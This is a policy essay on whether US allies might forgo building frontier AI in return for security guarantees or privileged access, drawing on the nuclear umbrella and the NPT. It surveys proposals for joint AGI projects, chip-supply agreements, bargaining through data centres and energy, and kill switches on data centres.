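# Security guarantees and privileged access as inducements for allies to forgo frontier AI

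## What the nuclear umbrella offered, and what allies would give up in AI

A security guarantee is a state's promise to defend another state against attack. The United States has given such guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia since the late 1940s and has backed them with its nuclear weapons. One purpose was to deter attacks by the Soviet Union, and later by China and North Korea. Another was to keep the allies from building nuclear weapons, since a country that trusts someone else's arsenal has less reason to pay for its own. Japan, South Korea and West Germany all stayed non-nuclear, though scholars disagree about how much of that was due to the guarantees.

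Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the capacity to train them. American and Chinese firms build nearly all of it, and other governments have begun to ask how far they can rely on models they don't own or control. One option, based on the nuclear precedent, is that an ally could leave frontier AI to the United States in return for protection or privileged access, meaning use of American technology earlier or on better terms than other foreign states get. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that frontier AI brings income as well as the safety and standing that nuclear weapons brought.

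### A promise that is hard to believe

Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to retaliate on its behalf. When the threat is nuclear, the arrangement is called a nuclear umbrella. An adversary must then consider the forces of the patron, the stronger state that provides the protection, as well as the ally's own. If the adversary fears the patron's retaliation enough, it doesn't attack, and the ally can do without its own nuclear weapons. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, counts over 30 countries in the American network of alliances and defence relationships. NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have explicit nuclear guarantees.

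Washington had its own reasons for offering the umbrella. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes* points to the markets it kept open to American trade. Washington also worried about the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. He had grounds for concern. According to van Hooft's *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), the countries that considered or started weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s included West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

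Few people doubt that a nuclear state would retaliate for an attack on its own cities, but its promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally is harder to believe, because doing so may bring missiles down at home. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Europeans knew that Soviet rockets could reach America, and in 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s, said that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. His figures were a quip, not a measurement, but the difference he described matters for any bargain over restraint. An ally decides whether to build its own weapon based on its own confidence in the guarantee, so a guarantee that deters the adversary can still fail to stop the ally from building.

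Van Hooft sorts American efforts to narrow this gap into three groups. First, American governments stationed thousands of troops on allied soil, so that any large attack would draw the United States in, and let NATO allies see and influence nuclear planning through the Nuclear Planning Group. Second, they kept a range of forces, from strong conventional armies to shorter-range nuclear arms, so that a president could respond to an attack without either surrendering or starting an all-out nuclear war. Third, they tried to make the American promise easier to believe by limiting the damage the United States would suffer if it kept it, through missile defences and plans to destroy enemy weapons before launch.

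The contribution of the troops and bombs is less certain. Gasser cites the political scientist Paul Huth, who concluded in 1988 that alliance ties do little for credibility unless the stronger state deploys forces on the weaker state's territory. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, using data for 1950 to 2000, found that a defence pact with a nuclear state helped deter attackers, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil added nothing. The findings need not conflict, since Huth meant forces of every kind. Neither shows how reassured the allies felt.

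An ally's great fear is abandonment, in which the patron fails or refuses to keep its promise when the ally needs it. Allies had new reasons for that fear in 2026. Van Hooft lists the American threat to annex Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark, and the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began without notifying allies. In its 2026 defence strategy, the US administration kept the nuclear guarantee to Europe but told Europeans to handle conventional defence themselves. Having fewer American soldiers in the way of an attack would make the nuclear promise harder to believe.

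Even a patron that stays can use alliance coercion, threatening to withdraw protection, trade or technology unless the ally changes its policy. Van Hooft notes that the United States used both coercion and reassurance to stop allied weapons programmes. This makes it hard to tell whether a given ally accepted an inducement or gave way to a threat.

Access to AI carries both dangers in a more everyday form. A nuclear guarantee faces its real test only in a crisis, whereas firms and ministries use AI models every working day, and a government can cut off access for a week. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes one such cutoff. In June 2026, an American directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the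 controls.

### The treaty bargain, and the room it leaves for hedging

The countries under the American umbrella also belong to a much wider bargain, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of July 1968 (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). The treaty separates the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from everyone else. The non-nuclear members undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that civil nuclear material stays in civil use (Article III). In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology, and members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information (Article IV). Article VI obliges every member to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", but sets no deadline. Any member may leave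 on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The treaty has had no expiry date since 1995, so the renunciation continues whether or not the disarmament talks make progress. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each broken down over a single regional issue.

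No article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits any member to defend another. Protection came from alliances, and most of the treaty's members were never under a nuclear umbrella. An AI scheme modelled on the treaty would therefore offer an ally something quite different from one modelled on the umbrella. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the treaty, under which participating states would export advanced AI chips in quantity only to countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards. Compliant countries could continue to train frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It would require every party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders,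 and would deny advanced chips to states outside the agreement. Patrons and allies alike would renounce superintelligence, whereas the nuclear treaty never required both to renounce nuclear weapons.

The civil nuclear work that Article IV permits also reduces the time a country would need to build a bomb. A country can therefore keep to the treaty and still hedge, staying under a patron's protection while keeping the means to do without it. Japan, with its large civil nuclear industry and stock of separated plutonium, is the standard example. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) want Europe to do the same in AI. Their "AI latency" means having enough computing power, data and skilled people to produce a good-enough model quickly if access to the best ones stopped. Europe would start with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are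 public, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects many countries to hedge in a similar way, combining assured access to foreign models with some capacity at home.

An AI hedge would lose its value faster than a nuclear one, though. Plutonium remains usable for decades, but Belfield points out that advanced chips fall behind within years or even months. A hedging state therefore has to keep buying new ones, quite possibly from the patron it is hedging against.

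### Three things an ally could forgo

In late 2026 the leading AI developers are American firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot behind them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of the frontier from a Californian law, which sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Published estimates up to the end of July 2026 put both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it. Most American allies are therefore AI middle powers, meaning they have economic or diplomatic weight but are not one of the two leading AI powers. Forgoing frontier AI could mean any of three things for these allies, some of which would require giving up much more than others.

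**A pledge not to train frontier models** is the closest match to Article II. For a country that trains none today, the pledge would change little in its first year, and the country would mostly be giving up the option to train them later. Much would depend on the threshold. Belfield notes that governments intend such thresholds to rise over time, so that they cover only a handful of the largest systems. If a pledge instead froze the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, it would become stricter every year as computing power got cheaper, and would eventually forbid ordinary models.

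**Allies would agree not to host the compute for training frontier models.** Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The same data centre can often do both, so a ban on hosting could hurt a country's use of AI as well as its ability to build it. Belfield describes a possible way round this, which is to cap how fast chips exchange data so that a buyer can't link them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. A patron might not want the ban anyway, because American firms are short of computing power and an ally with spare electricity is useful to them.

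A country can lose ownership of an AI firm while keeping its laboratory. Google bought the London firm DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House, a British policy institute, now judges the failure to keep it in British hands a major strategic loss. This was an ordinary sale, not part of a British promise to forgo AI, but it shows what an ally would lose by giving up ownership, since control and profits went abroad. Schwab and colleagues write that a state in this position has to govern models made by companies it "cannot license or tax". Anton Leicht, who writes on middle powers for the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits.

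Forgoing frontier AI usually means not training or owning frontier models, so an ally can still use models made elsewhere. A ban on hosting models would be a heavy additional demand.

### What the ally would get for it

| | What a nuclear ally received | What an AI ally might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | A promise to retaliate, often with American troops on its soil | The same military guarantee, perhaps with help against AI-enabled attacks |
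| Access | Civil nuclear technology, under inspection | Frontier models and chips, early or on guaranteed terms |
| Money | No share of any revenue, but no arsenal to pay for | Investment in data centres, contracts, or a share of the profits |
| A say in decisions | In NATO, consultation on nuclear planning and a veto over shared bombs | A vote in a joint project, or a technical veto over training |

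The comparison is weakest in the money row. Allies that went without nuclear weapons saved the cost of building and guarding them. An ally might also save a great deal by going without frontier AI firms, but it would still have to buy AI from foreigners, and its bill would grow as AI became more useful.

An AI bargain could in principle give allies more say in decisions than the nuclear umbrella does. NATO countries that host American bombs for their own aircraft must consent to the use of those bombs, but they have no veto over the rest of the American arsenal. Belfield outlines a joint project between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, loosely based on the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners differ in their payments, the technology they receive, their right to bid for subcontracts and their place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield also describes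 chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to that while its own companies are ahead.

No government appears to have formally offered an ally protection or access in return for a pledge not to build frontier AI, although private talks would leave little trace. Belfield's schemes are scenarios for discussion. The nearest real case is probably the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre venture Stargate. According to Chatham House, the Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and very large investment. But this is weaker than a signed pledge, and the Emirates have no explicit nuclear guarantee. They also had capital and energy to bargain with.

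### Three positions

Proposals for what allies should do fall into three camps, and Leicht has argued for each, depending on how reliable he assumes the United States to be. The first would accept the bargain. Allies would import frontier AI through negotiated deals, as Leicht suggests in *Import Imperatives*, and compete at using it, which Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, consider the race that middle powers can win. The second would bargain from strength. In *Cut Off*, Leicht wants allies to offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access, so that breaking the contract would hurt the companies too. The third would have allies build frontier AI together, which Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, with the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. The camps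 disagree first about whether Washington would keep a promise of access. Accepting the bargain requires considerable trust that it would, bargaining from strength tries to make that trust unnecessary, and building together assumes that Washington cannot be trusted. They also disagree about whether allies control anything the United States could not soon replace, whether a late starter could reach the frontier, and whether military protection can make up for income that goes to someone else.

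## The case for an alliance bargain: protection and access in return for restraint

People who favour a bargain usually start with cost. If past trends hold, Belfield expects one frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the chips and buildings behind it to cost roughly ten times as much. Few allied governments would spend that on something American firms already sell. They can't ignore it either, because firms, ministries and armed forces with weaker AI may lose out to rivals with stronger AI. The United States would gain from having fewer frontier projects, since each extra one gives spies another target and adds to the pressure on everyone to rush safety tests. On this view, allies should leave the training to the Americans and take secure access in return.

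In the nuclear version of this bargain, each side made a promise. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes it as robust extended deterrence in exchange for an explicit commitment to renounce nuclear ambitions. AI proposals rarely contain both promises. Some include a pledge by allies not to develop frontier AI, while others rely only on the expectation that allies won't try.

### Proposals that ask for a pledge

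In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2027 or 2028. His essay *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, sketches two offers to other countries. Close democratic allies would join the American project and contribute their chip industries and researchers. He models this offer on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool British and American work on the atomic bomb. A broader group, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that project members would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In exchange, they would forgo their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dual-use applications. Washington would run the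 project and, if necessary, enforce the ban on rival projects.

The Quebec precedent should worry an ally. Belfield points out that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, and that the Americans then shut them out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay, that no coordinated democratic coalition had formed by May 2026.

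Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the pledge in much more detail, as a draft treaty in plain English. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in the 1960s. The AGI project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. No member could train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without the project's approval. In return, members would get votes, a share of profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips.

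The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need at least five of the other eight founders to pass one. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. These provisions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works.

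A country outside the project that stayed below the training limit and attacked no member would get paid access to models, a small share of the profits and a commitment that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut other outsiders off from AI-related trade. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an earlier proposal, also relies on trade restrictions, using chip export controls to enforce a moratorium on training outside a single consortium. Forethought says the details of its own proposal are almost certainly wrong, and offers them so that others have something definite to criticise.

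Aschenbrenner and Forethought both propose offering outsiders a promise not to attack them. That promise could be valuable to a country facing a superintelligent arsenal, but unlike a nuclear umbrella, it would not oblige anyone to defend that country.

### Restraint through the supply of chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies more on control of chips than on pledges. Compliant countries could go on training frontier models, so an ally would give up secrecy more than capability. It would also have to track its advanced chips. Enforcement could be easier than it is for nuclear materials. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments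 could run the scheme. Belfield accepts that critics would call it unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty.

Belfield's second design, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, comes closer to an alliance bargain. Allies would contribute money, chip-making, researchers and electricity. The US government would make decisions after informing or consulting them, and American security agencies would guard the data centres in the US. Users in member countries could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to a licensed company or agency in each country, with inspections to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations elsewhere.

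Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Other developers would get them once the next generation arrived. The partnership would not ban rival projects, so a laboratory in Paris or Toronto could go on building models, but always with older equipment. Even though its government had not formally renounced anything, it would have no way to reach the frontier.

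Belfield cites the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35, as evidence that allies will pay into a project they don't control. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and the United States gets first access and the greatest military benefit. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of a data centre for a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations, and admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The comparison is weaker on possession, because an air force keeps the F-35s it buys on its own bases, while a ministry that uses a model over the internet loses access if the project disconnects it. Licensing the weights to allies would bring their position closer to that of an F-35 buyer.

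*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes three circles of cooperation, none of which requires members to stop developing AI. In the core circle, a few trusted governments, starting with Britain and the United States, would study the worst things an enemy could do with AI and prepare countermeasures. Members would need to bring expertise and tight security, and belonging to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would not automatically qualify a country. The second circle would consist of countries that supply chips and other hardware. The third would be a broader community that exchanges safety research and might include China.

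Zelikow and colleagues also describe a swap that resembles the nuclear bargain. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative offered civil nuclear help to countries that would forgo military uses. In the AI version, leading producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accepted safeguards on their own AI work, and might use export controls on hardware to enforce the terms. They think the idea is worth considering but don't endorse it, and they warn against formalising a divide between "haves" and "have nots" so early.

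One of their reasons is a problem for every proposal that promises access. Companies control the models, and governments have not settled how they will work with those companies. Washington owned the weapons behind its nuclear promise, but it does not own the models it would be promising to allies. It can order a company to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026. Making a company serve an ally for years on fixed terms would probably be harder, although American law gives the president some power to compel firms to do defence work. Belfield's partnership tries to avoid the problem by including the companies and letting them profit.

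### Proposals that expect allies not to try

In Chatham House's version of the bargain, which it calls alignment, an ally commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem, American or Chinese, and stops trying to build an independent one or to spread its purchases. In return, it receives guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs. Chatham House also lists security as a benefit but doesn't describe any new military commitment. The ally loses access to the rival bloc's technology and may have to adopt the superpower's standards even where they conflict with its own preferences.

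Little would stop the superpower from changing its mind. Chatham House therefore advises allies to set the terms in a bilateral agreement, including the conditions for suspending it, and to keep enough technical skill at home to be able to leave the arrangement. It considers alignment with the superpower most sensible for states that face acute threats, lack technical capacity or already have close ties to it, and calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to supply them. That bet looked risky in 2026, when The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported that Washington had swung between export controls and wider access for allies.

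Leicht asks for less commitment in *Import Imperatives*. An ally would buy from American developers under a framework agreement that covered government use and set conditions for contracts with private firms. The developers would keep control of the models, and the ally would enforce the terms mainly through the contract and its ability to buy elsewhere. Switching between suppliers protects the ally against price rises, and buying from data centres in several countries helps if a supplier starts to ration computing power. Because no contract can rule out a complete cutoff, Leicht would keep some secure domestic facilities for national security work, and a developer such as Mistral as a fallback for European allies.

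The fallback shows that Leicht isn't asking allies to renounce AI development. He objects to national champions mainly because of their effect on politics. A government that has put a few hundred million into a laboratory will be slow to admit that the money was wasted, and may push its own ministries and businesses towards a worse product to keep the laboratory in business. He would allow such companies limited support as long as it didn't hinder imports.

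Leicht also co-wrote a companion report on the American side of the bargain, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). It urges the United States to become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. Official policy is similar. According to the Atlantic Council, the American AI Export Program offers new financing and includes an initiative to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, says that allies don't have to choose between their own industrial champions and the American offer. Washington seems to want allies to buy American AI, even if they keep their own laboratories.

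### If the patrons stop too

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* changes what an ally has to accept, because the United States and China would also stop frontier development. Its limits are much tighter than those of the alliance schemes. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the usual frontier threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and require monitoring wherever more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips are kept together. Many developers well behind the frontier would have to give up work they already do.

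In return, allies would not fall further behind their patron in AI. Existing AI would stay in use and American firms would presumably go on selling it, but no country could build a much stronger successor and collect the income from it. Power would remain unequal, since the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. The suggested inducements for other countries are security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions and export controls for those that refuse.

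MIRI, the institute behind the draft, argues in *The Coalition* (2025) that wartime coalitions, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, are a better analogy than nuclear non-proliferation. Members would join mainly because they fear the same thing, rather than for what they are offered. This would remove the need for inducements, but only for governments that already believe superintelligence could destroy them. MIRI also acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

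An ally would have to consider what happens if its patron leaves the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no signatory can physically halt another's AI development, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and intends it to give leading signatories time to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. The notice would be much less useful to an ally with no large data centres. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would restart with most of the chips and engineers.

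### What the restraint is worth

Defenders of a bargain can say that most allies would give up very little, since they train no frontier models now and may never be able to. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It says mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to building frontier AI alone.

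A serious objection to this bargain is that the United States has no need to offer allies anything for their restraint if they can't build frontier AI. Leicht's plan in effect accepts this, since he expects allies to stay away from the frontier because trying would waste their money. He does want to make them a decent export offer, partly to stop them from trying anyway and to protect American sales. In the nuclear case, several allies had the industry to build a bomb, so the United States had reason to offer them something in return for restraint.

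The best reply is that a country behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The draft superintelligence treaty cites an estimate that the computing operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243, and an ally unable to reach the frontier of 2031 could by then build what only the leaders can build today. This wouldn't threaten a patron that only wants to stay ahead. But if the patron thinks certain capabilities are too dangerous for any additional state to have, it has a reason to offer inducements for restraint, and that reason gets stronger as the computing requirement falls. A pledge is therefore easier to justify on safety grounds than on commercial ones.

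A defence commitment is an odd inducement for Japan, South Korea and Germany because they already have one. Washington could offer them a stronger guarantee, but offering the existing one in exchange for restraint in AI would make it conditional, and the allies would see that as a threat. Belfield discusses military protection in the partnership as this kind of threat. If the United States excluded its allies, they might start a project of their own, and Washington could respond by threatening to stop defending the East Asian members against China. Belfield doubts that those countries could defend themselves, or that Britain or France would defend them in America's place.

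## The case that allies must secure access through bargaining power

An ally that buys American AI under contract has little protection if the Americans can break the contract without consequence. Advocates of bargaining power therefore want allies to depend on American frontier AI only while cutting them off would also hurt the United States or its companies. Leicht and the research group Forethought have made most of this case. Both doubt that allies could currently build their own frontier models, so their proposals mainly aim to make access last.

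### Why access may become scarce

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software, and offered it only to a short list of American companies. OpenAI then restricted access to a similar model. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht gives three reasons to expect more such restrictions.

Security is one reason for developers to restrict access. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so developers have reason to serve trusted defenders first. They also want to stop rivals from using a better model's answers to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation. Leicht thinks distillation helps developers such as DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind the leaders. A company with six months to earn back its research costs will want to know who its customers are, and honest foreign customers will face the same checks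 as everyone else.

Computing power is also scarce, so each answer from a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else. Microsoft, by contrast, can supply another copy of a program at very little cost, so it wants every customer it can get. The newest models, which Leicht expects firms and governments to need, have become more expensive to run, even though a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. If there isn't enough computing power for everyone, American customers may get priority. Supporters of the proposed GAIN Act wanted to give Americans first refusal on American chips, and Leicht can imagine the same rule for the output of American models.

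Finally, a government that controls access for safety reasons can start using that control for other ends. Leicht notes that the Trump administration likes to link separate disputes, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence during trade talks. An ally could secure its data centres, pay full price and still lose access in a quarrel over food standards. New data centres may eventually end the shortage of computing power, but they would not reduce the risk of losing access over an unrelated dispute.

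### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's main proposal is that allies offer cheap electricity in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. If an American company broke the contract, the host country would cut power to the company's data centre, leaving its chips idle. The company would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break the contract. The terms would have to be good enough for investors to accept the risk of a shutoff.

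American companies have reasons to build abroad. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, favour foreign partnerships, and Chatham House thinks energy could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. But an ally that can get a site running quickly has more to offer than one with cheap electricity and slow permits. In modelling by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), doubling the price of electricity cost an American data centre less than opening a year late. Most of the investment goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so only very large subsidies would make much difference.

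Contracts offer weak protection because, as Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an American sanctions order overrides them. For example, after the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Chavez thinks company safeguards can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but can't prevent it. Lobbying has a similar limit, since a company can do little about an order it doesn't yet know about.

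Still, a host would probably carry out its threat. It could easily cut power to a site on its own territory, and the same shortage that limits access would make the site harder to replace. The host might even seize the chips and run open-weight models on them, although this might deter other investors. The larger problem with the threat is that the host would suffer more than the company, because the host's ministries and firms would lose their AI at once while the company would lose one of its many sites.

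Hosting data centres also creates obligations and dangers. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes American data centres in the Gulf as a way for Washington to project power, because they tie the host to American technology. Data centres can also be military targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026.

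### Customers and shareholders

Forethought's plan for middle powers, which is separate from its draft treaty for a joint AGI project, proposes other ways to discourage a cut-off. One is to use a great deal of American AI, so that companies would lose more revenue by leaving. Leicht's point about computing power counts against this. A company that is short of chips can sell the same capacity to somebody else, whereas an ally that has rebuilt its public services around a model can't replace the model so easily.

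Once the leading developers sell shares to the public, allied governments could also invest billions or even trillions of dollars in them in return for guarantees of access. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, stresses how much these companies depend on America's deep capital markets and how much Anthropic wanted to be the first to list. An ally would therefore have the most influence while a company was raising money. Selling the shares later in protest would mostly hurt the seller, since the company would already have the cash. Shareholders, like customers, also can't overrule an export order.

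But shares, unlike the other remedies, would bring in income. An ally that owned enough of them would receive part of the profits from frontier AI without training a model, and might keep receiving it after losing access.

Forethought also suggests that an ally with secure access might not need to own a developer to stay prosperous. AI has to work alongside factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between developers pushes prices down, the owners of these assets could keep much of the gain from AI. This is plausible when AI is plentiful, but if computing power stays as scarce as Leicht expects, developers will have more customers than they can serve and little reason to cut prices.

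### Chips for access, and China as the other buyer

Forethought also proposes that allies in the chip supply chain keep supplying the United States as long as it keeps giving them frontier AI.

There is some evidence on how American officials view such a threat. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their governments' talks, between 2022 and 2024, on limiting sales to China by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States had a rule that would have let it impose the limits without Dutch consent, but it refrained from using the rule for some time. The main reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation. The Dutch might be more willing to retaliate in a fight over their own access to AI, because they would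 have more at stake. But a different president may not show them the goodwill that protected them in those talks.

Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger country can't easily replace what it sells, would lose more than the supplier from a break, and can't force the supplier to give in by escalating. ASML clearly meets only the first condition.

Timing makes the other two harder to meet. Leicht observes that nobody can stockpile AI, so a cut-off takes effect immediately, while chips already in American data centres would keep working through an embargo. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?*, a quantitative model of attacks on AI infrastructure, suggests that stopping chip production matters a great deal early on and much less once the chips needed for superintelligence are in place. The model assumes that factories are destroyed, but an embargo would have much the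 same effect. An ally would therefore have to endure its own losses for months or years before the Americans felt most of theirs. Stanford FSI adds that the threat may work only once, because buyers would then look for other suppliers.

Allies might gain bargaining power by pooling the supplies they control. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a coalition that would use Dutch machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy together as leverage. The coalition would cost far less than a joint frontier laboratory and could build one later if bargaining failed. guywj admits that Washington might break up the coalition one member at a time. Brookings opposes using these supplies as a weapon at all, and expects that even a cautious coalition could face American restrictions on chips and pressure through security ties. The pressure would be especially hard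 on Japan and South Korea, which have some of the most valuable supplies and rely on American troops.

Forethought would strengthen the threat by giving allies an alternative. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, they could sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. Switching to Chinese models would be much easier than switching allegiance, and it wouldn't require Chinese hardware, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). Leicht cautions that open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and that China could stop publishing them once other countries depended on them.

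Chinese models could therefore reduce the harm from a cut-off, but the threat to supply China's chip industry is hard to believe from a country that needs American protection against China. The threat would be more believable from a European state, though Washington could still respond by reducing its military commitment there.

### A right to disable American data centres

A superintelligent system might let the United States do without its allies' chips, and the allies could then no longer punish a broken promise by withholding chips. Forethought therefore suggests that allies eventually demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington ended their access. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

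That group designed its switches for two rivals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Computing power would keep accumulating during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart faster than before. Kokotajlo (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes two safeguards. Each country could hold switches over the other's new data centres, or each could build its own in third countries where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. Using either safeguard would return both sides to roughly where they started. In the allied version, only the United States would put its data centres at risk. It would get a reliable supply of chips in return, but a president who thought the country could soon manage without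 that supply would have little reason to agree.

The switches might also achieve less than allies hoped. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* finds that even losing 90% of a country's existing AI computing power would have little effect on its long-run progress, because so much more comes into use each year. Across all its scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. A government could recover much of the lost time by giving most of the surviving chips to its leading developer, which would presumably leave even less for foreign customers. However, the model leaves out the economic damage, which would be enormous and might deter Washington by itself.

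An ally would probably not use the switch. It would already have lost access, but it could still lose American military protection, and Washington might treat the destruction of its data centres as an act of war whatever a treaty said. An American president could doubt that Tokyo would give up American protection to punish a broken AI contract, much as de Gaulle doubted the American promise to defend Europe.

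### Models that refuse to subdue allies

Forethought groups all these measures into the first stage of its plan, in which allies try to keep as much economic and military power as they can. Countries that already have nuclear weapons would keep a force that could survive an attack and strike back. The second stage is for allies that see the United States heading for total dominance anyway. They would first ask for a pause in AI development. If Washington refused, they would demand that it build its superintelligence to refuse any request to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. A more ambitious version would also require continued sharing of AI and other technology.

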